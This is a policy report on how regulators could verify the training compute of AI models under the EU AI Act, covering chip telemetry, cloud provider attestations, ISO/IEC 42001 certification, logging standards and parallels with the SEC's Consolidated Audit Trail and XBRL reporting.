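Readings from a chip's counters can be used to check utilisation, but they pass through several layers of software before anyone signs them. The driver reads the counter, a monitoring tool collects the value, and a logging program writes it to a file. The machine's operator controls all this software and could change the value at any of these steps. Signing the log protects the value only against later changes.

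With authenticated telemetry, each chip would sign its own readings as it takes them, using a key that the operator can't extract, so any later change would invalidate the signature. If each chip also kept a running total of the FLOP it performed, and nobody could reset it, a regulator could compare a cluster's total with the runs that the developer declared. In phase 1, each chip should add about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to its total, or more if it recomputes activations.

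Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement about its firmware and settings, as PAL*M shows, but the statement does not include a count of operations. Adding one might be fairly simple for Nvidia, although the regulator would then have to trust Nvidia's design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss several other proposals, including accelerators with secure execution, separate processors that monitor a chip's memory, and network cards with added verification chips. They estimate that purpose-built hardware would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They also doubt that countries would accept an international agreement that depended on a few companies' proprietary chips. An open hardware design would avoid this dependence, but countries would first have to agree on the design.

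Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose measuring the network instead of the chips. In a large training run, servers constantly exchange intermediate results. An auditor could install a device on the cables that hashes this traffic, then check whether the declared training would have produced the same messages. A cheaper version would use programmable network cards that the developer already owns, with firmware that signs a record of the traffic. They consider this version weaker because a well-resourced developer might be able to compromise the firmware or the supply of cards.

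They argue that an independent witness is essential because the developer produces all the other hashes and could invent a consistent set for training that never happened. A developer trying to stay under a threshold might do this to present a shorter training history that ends in the same model. The network devices would make a false history much harder to invent, but they would not capture traffic between chips in the same server or anything on a cluster without such devices.

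### A second signature from the cloud provider

A cloud provider can act as a witness without new hardware. It already knows how many chips a customer rented, of which type and for how long. If the provider signed a statement for each job, a program could match it to the developer's statement by job number and dates.

Comparing the provider's signed statements with the developer's would be most useful for finding omissions, as when an analyst compares a tracker with cloud bills. If the developer left out phase 2, the provider's total would exceed the developer's by 81,920 chip-days (4,096 chips for 20 days). To hide the phase, the provider would also have to sign a false statement, which would contradict its own invoices.

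The provider usually can't confirm utilisation, because it rents out the chips without knowing how efficiently the customer's code uses them. But the regulator can calculate it from the provider's figures and the architecture-based estimate. The two training phases took 286,720 hardware days, enough for 2.48 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. The architecture-based estimate of 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 36% of that, which is a normal utilisation for a language model. If the developer had declared only half its training tokens, the result would be 18%, just below the usual range. That would justify asking for the token logs, though it wouldn't prove anything. This comparison is stronger than one between two of the developer's own figures, because the developer controls only one of the figures.

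A second signature adds much less when the developer and the provider are one company, as at Google. Two departments may hold separate keys, but their shared management could have both sets of records changed before anyone signs them. An independent append-only log would prevent later changes but would accept a false statement if both departments signed it. The provider also has no customer to bill, so there may be no invoice that an outside accountant has checked.

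For such a company, the AI Office would need evidence from outside the company. The electricity supplier can confirm how much power the data centre used, and the chip manufacturer can confirm how many chips it delivered. Neither can tell which model the chips were training, so the company could still attribute some of the example run's hardware days to another project. To disprove that, the AI Office would need access to the machines or testimony from someone who worked on the run.

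## ISO/IEC 42001 and standards for AI logging

When a developer trains models in its own data centres, few outsiders see its records, but a certification auditor may. Companies hire these auditors to confirm that they follow a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023.

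ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it specifies what an organisation must have in place, such as written procedures, people responsible for them and regular reviews, rather than what goes into a file, as formats such as CycloneDX do. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), it has the same clause structure as standards for managing quality and security, and applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. Because it has to suit both a hospital with one diagnostic tool and a company with 100,000 chips, it can't be very specific about either.

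### How certification works

ISO does not certify anyone. A company hires an independent certification body, and the process normally has five steps:

1. The company defines the scope, meaning the parts of its work that the certificate will cover.
2. An auditor reads the company's policies and procedures to see whether it is ready.
3. Auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records.
4. The company corrects any failure to meet a requirement, and the certification body issues a certificate for three years.
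5. Auditors return about once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires.

The scope can exclude training altogether. If the certified organisation is part of a larger company, the standard defines "organisation" as only the part within the scope. The developer in the example run could therefore certify the division that sells access to the model and leave out the team that runs the training cluster. The certificate would be valid even if no auditor had examined any logs from phase 1.

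In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Bedrock gives customers access to models that several companies trained, so the certificate is little evidence of how those companies recorded their training. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025. For any developer, a regulator would have to read the certificate's scope statement to find out whether the audit covered training records.

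Sampling limits what an audit can find. Suppose the developer ran 400 jobs on its cluster during the year and the auditor examines 20 chosen at random. If engineers failed to keep proper records for 40 of the 400 jobs, the auditor has an almost 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the only badly documented job is the one that generated the synthetic text, the chance is 5%. If nobody entered that job in the list of 400, the auditor can't pick it. Audits are therefore much better at finding widespread failures than single omissions, but near a threshold a single omission can change the legal result.

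A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds to the general rules for such bodies, including rules on what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. An auditor with that knowledge is more likely to notice a procedure that confuses "GPU utilisation" with the share of peak speed, though the auditor's job is still to assess the management system, not to measure compute.

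### Clauses that affect training records

The clauses and controls below are from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text. Controls, whose numbers begin with A, are measures a company selects according to its risks.

| Clause or control | What the organisation must do | Application to the example run |
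|---|---|---|
| 7.5.3 | Keep required documents available and protected, and control changes, retention and disposal | Decide who can edit the phase 1 log and how long to keep it |
| 8.1 | Keep enough records to be confident that processes went as planned | Show that phase 2 followed its plan |
| 9.1 | Decide what to measure, how and when | Measure training compute, if the developer chooses to |
| A.4.3 | Document the data it used | List the web text and the synthetic text |
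| A.4.5 | Document its systems and computing resources | Describe the training cluster |
| A.6.2.3 | Document the system's design and development | Describe the architecture and how the team trained the model |
| A.6.2.7 | Decide what technical documentation each audience needs, including supervisory authorities, and provide it | Prepare the documentation for the AI Office |
| A.6.2.8 | Decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | Decide whether to log training at all |
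| A.7.3 | Document how it acquired and selected data | Note that some text is synthetic |
| A.7.5 | Define a process for recording where data came from | Set out how engineers should trace the synthetic text |

None of these prescribes a data format. Clause 3.10 allows documented information to be "in any format and media", and clause 7.5.2 requires only that the format be appropriate. A spreadsheet, a scanned letter or a PROV file could all conform, so a developer can obtain a certificate even if no program can read its training records.

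Control A.4.5 comes closest to the hardware-based estimate, but it doesn't require the numbers in the formula. The guidance suggests describing the system's resource needs, the equipment's location, the processing resources (including network and storage) and the hardware's environmental impact. It doesn't mention the number of chips, their time in use, their peak speed or their utilisation. An auditor might accept an entry as thin as "GPU cluster in our own data centre".

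The provenance guidance for A.7.5 is more useful. It suggests recording the creation, updating and transfer of data, and considering transformations too. An engineer who followed it would record the job that generated the synthetic text, as well as the later filtering and copying that can break a trace in OpenLineage. The guidance on quantities is still weak. For A.7.3, it suggests documenting the quantity of data needed, which for synthetic text could mean the tokens the developer kept for training, not the 2.7 trillion it generated.

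A developer may also leave out controls. Under clause 6.1.3, it assesses its risks, chooses controls and writes a "statement of applicability" that lists them and gives reasons for including or excluding each control. It can ignore the guidance without giving a reason. Only the main clauses, such as 7.5.3 and 9.1, apply to every certified organisation.

The statement of applicability could help the AI Office more than the certificate. The office may request only what it strictly needs, which is difficult when it doesn't know what records a developer keeps. If the statement includes A.4.5, the office knows that descriptions of the computing resources should exist, and if it includes A.7.5, that a procedure for data provenance should exist. It can then ask for both. If a developer has thousands of chips but excluded A.4.5, the office can ask why it decided it didn't need to document them.

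The standard sets no minimum period for keeping training logs. A developer could adopt and follow a policy of deleting them after six months, unless a law required it to keep them longer, even if that left no training logs for the AI Office to request.

### An audit of the example run

Suppose the certificate's scope includes the training team, and the auditor's sample happens to include phase 1. The auditor might ask these questions.

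| Question | Satisfactory evidence | Problem that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team have a procedure for recording training jobs? | An approved document with an owner and a version number | The procedure defines utilisation as the share of time the chips were busy |
| Did the team follow it? | A complete record for phase 1 | Nobody registered the synthetic data job |
| Does the team protect the records? | Restricted access, backups and a history of changes | An administrator with full access changed a record without leaving a trace |
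| Can the team find the records? | An engineer retrieves the phase 1 log during the visit | The log contains the wrong number of chips |
| What does the team do when a record is missing? | A report on an earlier case, its cause and the correction | The lost record belonged to a run that contributed to the model |

An audit checks whether a company follows the standard and its own rules, so a company can pass while following a bad rule. The auditor would not multiply 8,192 chips by 25 days, their peak speed and their utilisation, or add up the stages to reach 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the procedure told engineers to enter the wrong measure of utilisation, every record would match the procedure and the compute figure would still be wrong.

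Clause 9.1 requires methods of measurement that produce valid results, which gives a knowledgeable auditor some grounds to object. But it also lets the developer decide what to measure. If the developer never chose to measure compute, the auditor has no method to criticise.

The law might bring compute into the audit indirectly. Control A.8.5 covers a company's obligations to report information about its AI systems, and for a large developer these could include the documentation that the AI Office can request. An auditor could then reasonably ask who calculates the compute figure, which logs they use and who approves the result. A procedure that covered those points would also save the AI Office work by showing where each input came from.

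The timing of visits is another limitation. The two training phases of the example run take 45 days in total, so the whole run could fall between two annual visits. The auditor would then see only the records the developer had kept, and would depend on them almost as much as the AI Office does.

### Standards for logs and data

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to a record format because it covers the logs themselves. The November 2025 draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists five components that a log entry can have: a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a level of severity. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are adopting the text. An entry for a crash in phase 1 could give the time, the server that failed, a code for hardware failure, the number of chips before and after the crash as the data, and a high severity.

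However, the standard doesn't require anyone to log chip counts. Developers choose which events to log based on the risks their system poses. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, explains that the draft imposes no fixed schema, although an annex contains a sample data structure. The required contents mostly concern errors, including the operation that failed, any retries and the steps taken to recover. In a training log, those details would help an analyst work out which parts of phase 1 ran twice, but would not provide N or U.

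The draft also requires technical documentation to specify the structure of the logs. If developers did this for training logs, the AI Office could use the specification to match each developer's field names to common definitions.

ISO/IEC 24970 is mostly about systems in operation. Its definition of auditability refers to evidence about the "operation and use" of an AI system, and most of the events the standard covers involve users, attacks, unusual inputs or declining performance. The November draft's subclause on logging the development of machine-learning models "for auditability purposes" is less than a page long. The draft also allows for logging during design and testing, so a developer could voluntarily apply the standard to training.

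The May 2026 draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 by reference and is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It covers events related to hazards, monitoring after release, support for the companies that use a system, and signs that someone has substantially modified it. Retraining a released system might count as such a modification, but the original training run happens before any of these events.

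*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. The international text supplies the technical content, and the European text connects it to the AI Act. If the AI Office wanted a common compute record, the same arrangement could let it reuse an international definition, but these standards do not yet contain one.

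The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers training, but its subject is data quality. Part 4, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises, provides a process for ensuring the quality of training and evaluation data, including how people label it. A developer that followed this process would probably have better records of how it filtered the synthetic text, but those records, like a Croissant file, wouldn't show how many tokens the model processed.

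A proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25623, might eventually be more relevant. *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework* (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes a general framework for documenting models throughout their life cycle, which could include fields for parameters and tokens processed. The proposal went to a ballot in November 2024.

The table gives each standard's status in late 2026 and how far it covers training.

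| Standard | Status | Coverage of training |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 | Procedures and documentation, but no compute fields |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft reached by June 2026 | One short subclause on model development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | None specifically, since its events concern released systems |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Published in 2024 | Quality of training data |
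| ISO/IEC 25623 | Proposal put to a ballot in November 2024 | Model documentation, with fields still to be settled |
| EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026 | Quality management for high-risk AI systems |

*Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already lists the logging standard under its 2026 number but lists the European version as a final draft.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

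In EU law, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write in support of a law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the finished text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company therefore doesn't have to prove from scratch that its own method is good enough.

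EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026).

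ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows that Slovenia published its national version in May. But adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not create a presumption of conformity without a reference in the Official Journal. A developer therefore can't substitute an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for following EN 18286.

EN 18286 would not help settle a dispute over whether training the example model took 9.5 × 10²⁴ or 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The standards that the Commission requested support the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The duty to document a general-purpose model's compute is in a separate part of the Act. The Code of Practice is a route to compliance with that part until a harmonised standard exists. If the example model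 became part of a recruitment tool, the tool's supplier could rely on EN 18286 for its own quality management system, but this would not establish how much compute the model's training took.

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could define a compute record with the number of chips, duration, peak speed and utilisation for each stage. Developers would have a strong reason to use this record, because doing so would bring the presumption of conformity. The standard could adopt existing formats such as PROV or CycloneDX and add the missing definitions. The presumption should cover the method of documentation but not the accuracy of the numbers. Otherwise, a developer could answer doubts about its chip count by showing that it had used the required format.

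Such a standard would probably take years. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards for high-risk systems ready by the end of 2026, including forming a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Yet the European logging standard was still a draft for comment in May 2026. A delegated act on measurement methods might be faster, since the Commission could write the definitions itself.

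It also matters who writes the definitions. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in the development of harmonised AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Experts from AI developers would be an obvious choice to help define utilisation or synthetic data, because few others have run a cluster of that size, but they would also know which definitions kept their employers' models below 10²⁵.

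### Whether certification improves the evidence

The case for certification is that it makes records more likely to exist. In an uncertified company, the phase 1 log might survive only because one engineer kept a copy. A company whose certification covers training should have someone responsible for the log, a rule about deleting it, and internal audits that check whether people follow the rule. Clause 10.2 also requires the company to look for the cause of a failure and for similar failures. If an internal auditor found that the synthetic data job had no record, the team would have to consider whether other jobs also lacked records.

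Control A.3.3 could also help with false records. It requires a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity or confidentiality and protection from reprisals. An engineer whose manager had altered a chip count could report it internally before turning to the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The engineer would have to trust the company's process, which seems least likely if senior managers ordered the change.

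Sceptics argue that certification checks paperwork without improving the evidence, and they are mostly right about compute records. The developer pays the auditor and decides the scope, what to measure, the format, which controls to exclude and how long to keep the logs. A company could therefore keep vague compute records and still be certified without breaking any rule.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires only modest protection against tampering. Its text calls for "adequate" protection and mentions loss of integrity as one example of what to guard against. Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that the standard, like the EU's logging rules, now presumes records that an independent party can check, but this reads a good deal into that wording. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also examined the documentation of 11 tools for monitoring AI agents and found that none could prove cryptographically that a stored record was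 unaltered. A developer could probably satisfy an auditor by keeping its training logs in a similar tool and restricting access to it. It could also sign each log and send the hash to an outside register, but the standard doesn't require this.

A certificate whose scope covers training gives the AI Office reason to expect an answer when it asks for logs, but not to believe the compute figure. Certification would be considerably more useful if the office published a schema for compute records. The developer could adopt the schema as one of its own rules, and clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check conformity with those rules as well as with the standard. The certification auditor would then have precise definitions to test the records against, and could use a program to check all 400 jobs for missing fields and impossible values instead of sampling 20. Finding an unregistered job would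 still require outside records, such as electricity bills.

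## What standardized records did for financial regulators

US financial regulators have already replaced scattered records with a common system, and their experience suggests what a schema for compute records could achieve. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators had to reconstruct the crash from records that exchanges and brokers kept in many different forms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then required the industry to build a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

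### Reconstructing the flash crash

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date). Twelve days after the crash, their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described the methods for collecting trading data as "neither standardized nor fully automated". In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), told senators that investors had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m. on May 6.

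Investigators suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn from the market, and wanted to know whether this began with futures or with shares. Records of completed trades couldn't show that, so the investigators needed thousands of companies' order books, which list every outstanding offer to buy or sell at each price. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes the sources they had.

| Source | Contents | Main problem |
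|---|---|---|
| "Blue sheets" from brokers | Completed trades, with customers' names | Dates but no times, and a separate request to each broker |
| Order Audit Trail System (OATS) | Orders and trades reported by brokers | No activity on the exchanges themselves |
| Exchanges' own audit trails | Orders on one exchange | Differing formats and no customer names |
| Order book data from four exchanges | Outstanding orders | Only part of the market |

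The staff first tried to combine OATS with several exchanges' audit trails. They could follow trading in a particular share but couldn't rebuild the order books, mainly because they couldn't identify duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. An analyst who adds up token counts from a crashed run and its restart faces a similar problem with duplicates.

The staff then turned to the four exchanges' order book data, which held more than 5.3 billion records. Testing even small changes to how they combined the records took a lot of computer time. The work took nearly five months, and the result covered an estimated 90% of that day's trades and orders.

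The CFTC finished a second-by-second analysis of the main stock index future by early July, about two months after the crash. It needed only one order book, whereas the SEC needed thousands, so the state of the records only partly explains the difference in speed. But neither agency could say which market had failed first until the SEC had finished its own analysis. The joint report, dated 30 September, concluded that buyers had disappeared first from the futures market and then from the stock market.

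Better computers had not made this kind of investigation faster. The official report on the October 1987 crash came out about three months later, in January 1988. Schapiro pointed out that investigators in 1987 could concentrate on one or two markets, while by 2010 an order could pass through several in milliseconds. Trading volume in New York Stock Exchange-listed shares had also grown, from about 600 million shares on the key day in 1987 to 10.3 billion on the day of the flash crash.

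### How the audit trail links and checks records

The Consolidated Audit Trail follows each order from the customer's instruction to its execution or cancellation. Brokers and exchanges both report what they did, using their own order numbers. Suppose a broker records a customer's order as A1 and sends it to an exchange under the number R7. The exchange reports that it received R7, renumbered it E5 and executed it. The central database links the two reports through the number they share, R7, then gives the whole chain a single ID. The hash of checkpoint A could connect the two phases of the example run in the same way.

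The SEC first proposed that every order carry one number throughout its life. After consultation, it required only that the database be able to link the reports accurately, which let firms keep their internal numbering.

Linking also depends on time, so the rule requires firms to synchronise the clocks they use to record orders. Investigators can then put events from different firms in sequence. A new SEC proposal would set the tolerance at 50 milliseconds for most clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for three years.

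The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the timetable, in Eastern Time, for a day's data.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., 1 day after trading | Firms report their orders and trades |
| Noon, 1 day after | The database operator tells firms about errors |
| 8 a.m., 2 days after | Regulators can see the unprocessed data |
| 8 a.m., 3 days after | Firms submit corrections |
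| 8 a.m., 6 days after | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

Errors were common in the older system, OATS. The brokers' regulator, FINRA, ran 152 checks on each reported event, or over 40 billion checks a day, which implies about 260 million events a day. It rejected almost 425,000 reports a day, roughly 0.16% if each report covered one event. But if one broker reported sending an order to another and the second never reported receiving it, neither had to correct the record, so the mismatch stayed in the data permanently. The operator of the new database tells firms when their reports fail to link so that they can correct them.

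FINRA shut down its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) in September 2021, once reporting to the new system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, was reliable enough. FINRA's conditions for the shutdown included an error rate of at most 5% before corrections and 2% after them.

### Delays, costs and lawsuits

The SEC proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the flash crash and adopted the rule in July 2012. The SEC left the design to the exchanges and FINRA and did not approve their plan until November 2016. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system fully operational in July 2024.

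The SEC had planned to require firms to report in a uniform format, but the 2012 rule required only that the database present the data to regulators in a uniform format. Firms still submit data in a range of formats, and the operator has to convert it. The SEC says this conversion uses computing power and can make the data harder to process and interpret. It has asked whether everyone should use a common standard, such as the FIX protocol that many trading systems already use.

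The system has also cost much more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Trading volume explains much of the increase. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are comparable, the cost per record was lower than expected, because volume was more than ten times the forecast and the budget was about four and a half times the estimate. The exchanges have since reduced the budget to $156 million for 2026, partly because the SEC relaxed the requirements for linking and storing data. The exchanges may now delete any data more than three years old.

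Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote on the committee that runs it. Each exchange has one vote, even when several belong to the same company. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, said that the committee could completely ignore the brokers' advisory group and had done so.

Privacy was another source of conflict, because the original plan would have put the Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of millions of investors in one database. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025, and made the changes permanent in January 2026. A broker now converts a customer's Social Security number into a code, and a separate part of the system converts that code into a customer ID. Regulators can follow one customer's trades across brokers without knowing who the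 customer is, and must ask a broker for the name if they need it. The method works less well for foreigners, who may have several government IDs and so receive several customer IDs.

Opponents also went to court. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action dispute the SEC's authority to require the system. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan for sharing the system's costs among exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged it the same month.

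On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which established the audit trail (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The SEC would take over the database and fund it with money from Congress, while firms would keep reporting much the same data. The brokers' trade group, SIFMA (2026), supports the plan. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

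### Whether investigations became faster

In 2012 the SEC believed that an audit trail would have dramatically shortened the flash crash investigation, but nobody has tested that prediction on a similar event. Regulators can now get linked data in six days, while SEC staff spent nearly five months producing an incomplete version, which gives the prediction some support. Regulators would still need time to analyse the data and agree on a report.

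The wait for routine surveillance has hardly changed, since FINRA typically began checking for misconduct across firms five business days after it received the OATS data. The audit trail mainly improved coverage by including exchanges and options, connecting orders across firms and giving access to every regulator involved.

The audit trail proved useful when SEC staff investigated the trading frenzy in the video game retailer GameStop for *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021). They used it to count the accounts trading the shares each day. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Previously, they would have had to collect the figures from each broker. But the report appeared about nine months after the events, so it is not evidence that the SEC now finishes investigations sooner.

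Supporters such as the campaign group Better Markets still rely heavily on the flash crash in their arguments. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, argues that the reconstruction took months largely because the SEC had neither the tools nor the data. That is a fair description of 2010, but it doesn't show that a system on this scale was necessary. In its 2026 release, the SEC asked whether other data sources would be enough.

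### Company accounts in XBRL

Company accounts are closer to training records in that a single party writes them. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format that labels each figure in a set of accounts with a tag, so that software can recognise revenue or debt wherever it appears. The tags come from a published list, but companies can create their own if none fits. The SEC began requiring XBRL in 2009, starting with the largest companies.

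Bank regulators adopted XBRL, a machine-readable reporting format, for the quarterly reports of more than 8,000 US banks. In *Improved Business Process Through XBRL*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (2006), which coordinates those regulators, reported that 95% of reports passed the regulators' checks when they first arrived, up from 66% under the old system. Each analyst could also handle 550 to 600 banks, up from 450 to 500.

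Those figures come from the project's sponsors and have no control group. Besides changing the format, the regulators published their validation formulas so that banks' software could run the checks before filing, and banks had to correct or explain anything that failed. These checks probably account for much of the improvement, since tagging numbers doesn't by itself correct arithmetic errors.

Weaker checks let errors through in the first XBRL accounts filed with the SEC. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does It Add Up?*, tested whether the figures in filings from about 400 large companies added up to the totals that the tags implied. About a quarter had errors, for reasons such as missing values and reversed plus and minus signs. Many of these mistakes arose in the tagging, since the companies already had audited accounts.

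Custom tags caused a different problem by giving some items two names. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) found that 40% of the tags companies had invented in early filings were unnecessary because the official list already had an equivalent. A program comparing companies would treat the two names as different items, and the same problem would arise if AI developers added their own PROV fields for items that already had a name.

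Studies of investors and analysts found mixed effects. *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) compared companies that had to adopt XBRL with others around the time they filed their annual reports. In the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened for the adopters. This gap tends to grow when some traders know more than others, so the tags may at first have helped mainly the investors who had software to read them. *XBRL's Impact on Analyst Forecast Behavior* (Liu, Wang and Yao, 2014) found that more analysts followed companies after the mandate and analysts' forecasts were more accurate.

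### What applies to training records

The biggest difference between trades and training runs is that a trade has at least two sides, so an exchange's report can reveal an order that a broker left out. A training run is a rare event that the developer records mostly by itself, although a cloud provider may hold a second set of records. If the developer in the example run omitted the synthetic data job, no mismatch with another company's report would automatically reveal the omission. The securities industry may also move away from double reporting, because some trading firms want to drop it to save money and the SEC has asked whether it makes the data more accurate.

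Comparing training records to financial accounts also makes them look more reliable than they are. An outside auditor checks a company's revenue against invoices and bank statements before anyone tags it, but no comparable profession checks a compute total. The XBRL studies therefore suggest that a schema could reduce mistakes in reporting a number, but they offer little evidence on whether it would stop a developer from inventing one.

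Market regulators can accept an error rate of 2% because they look for patterns in millions of orders. The example run has three stages, and one wrong entry can move it across the EU threshold. The AI Office also has too few runs to learn what is normal as easily as FINRA can, so it would have to examine each important model individually.

The AI Office also lacks the institutions that the SEC could build on. US brokers had answered standard data requests for decades before the audit trail, and the exchanges and FINRA could discipline members that reported badly. No organization has a similar role among AI developers. Even with these institutions, the SEC needed twelve years to complete the audit trail and faced several lawsuits.

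Some of that delay and expense should be avoidable. The audit trail is costly largely because it stores trillions of events, whereas the compute record for a training run would be a small file. The AI Office would also deal with far fewer companies than the SEC does. The hard part would be agreeing on definitions, which developers would have the same incentive as brokers to dispute.

Shared identifiers are the easiest practice to adopt. Companies reporting to the audit trail can keep their own internal names as long as each record shares an identifier with the next. Identifiers also don't have to reveal what they stand for, as the trail's customer IDs show. That would matter to developers who want to keep their datasets secret.

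Training records also need accurate times, but with much less precision than financial records. A 50-millisecond error would make no difference to the example run, but a time zone error could. If someone recorded the start in Central European Time and the end in California time, without stating either, phase 1 would appear nine hours shorter and the hardware total would fall to 9.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. A schema can prevent this by requiring a time zone.

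Validation at the time of filing would be a larger change, because developers currently give the AI Office compute records only on request. A broker hears about an error by noon on the day it reports, while its staff can still find the cause, but a developer might get its first question a year after training, when the engineer who set up the run has left. If developers had to file a short record after each phase, software could immediately reject any record that lacked a time zone or number format, or that reported a utilisation of 95%. The AI Office should publish these checks in advance, as bank regulators did, so that developers can run them before filing.

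Someone also has to maintain the schema. New training methods will need new fields, just as new kinds of orders did, and if the official schema falls behind, developers will invent their own fields. The maintainer should consult developers without letting them control the definitions, and should insist on one format from the start. The SEC conceded on the single format in 2012 and was still asking how to fix the problem in 2026.

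Regulators would still need to request original records under a common system. When the SEC adopted the audit trail, it expected to keep asking firms for data directly whenever it suspected that their trading differed from their reports. The AI Office would need the same access to training logs, and would probably use it more often because it has fewer independent reports to compare.
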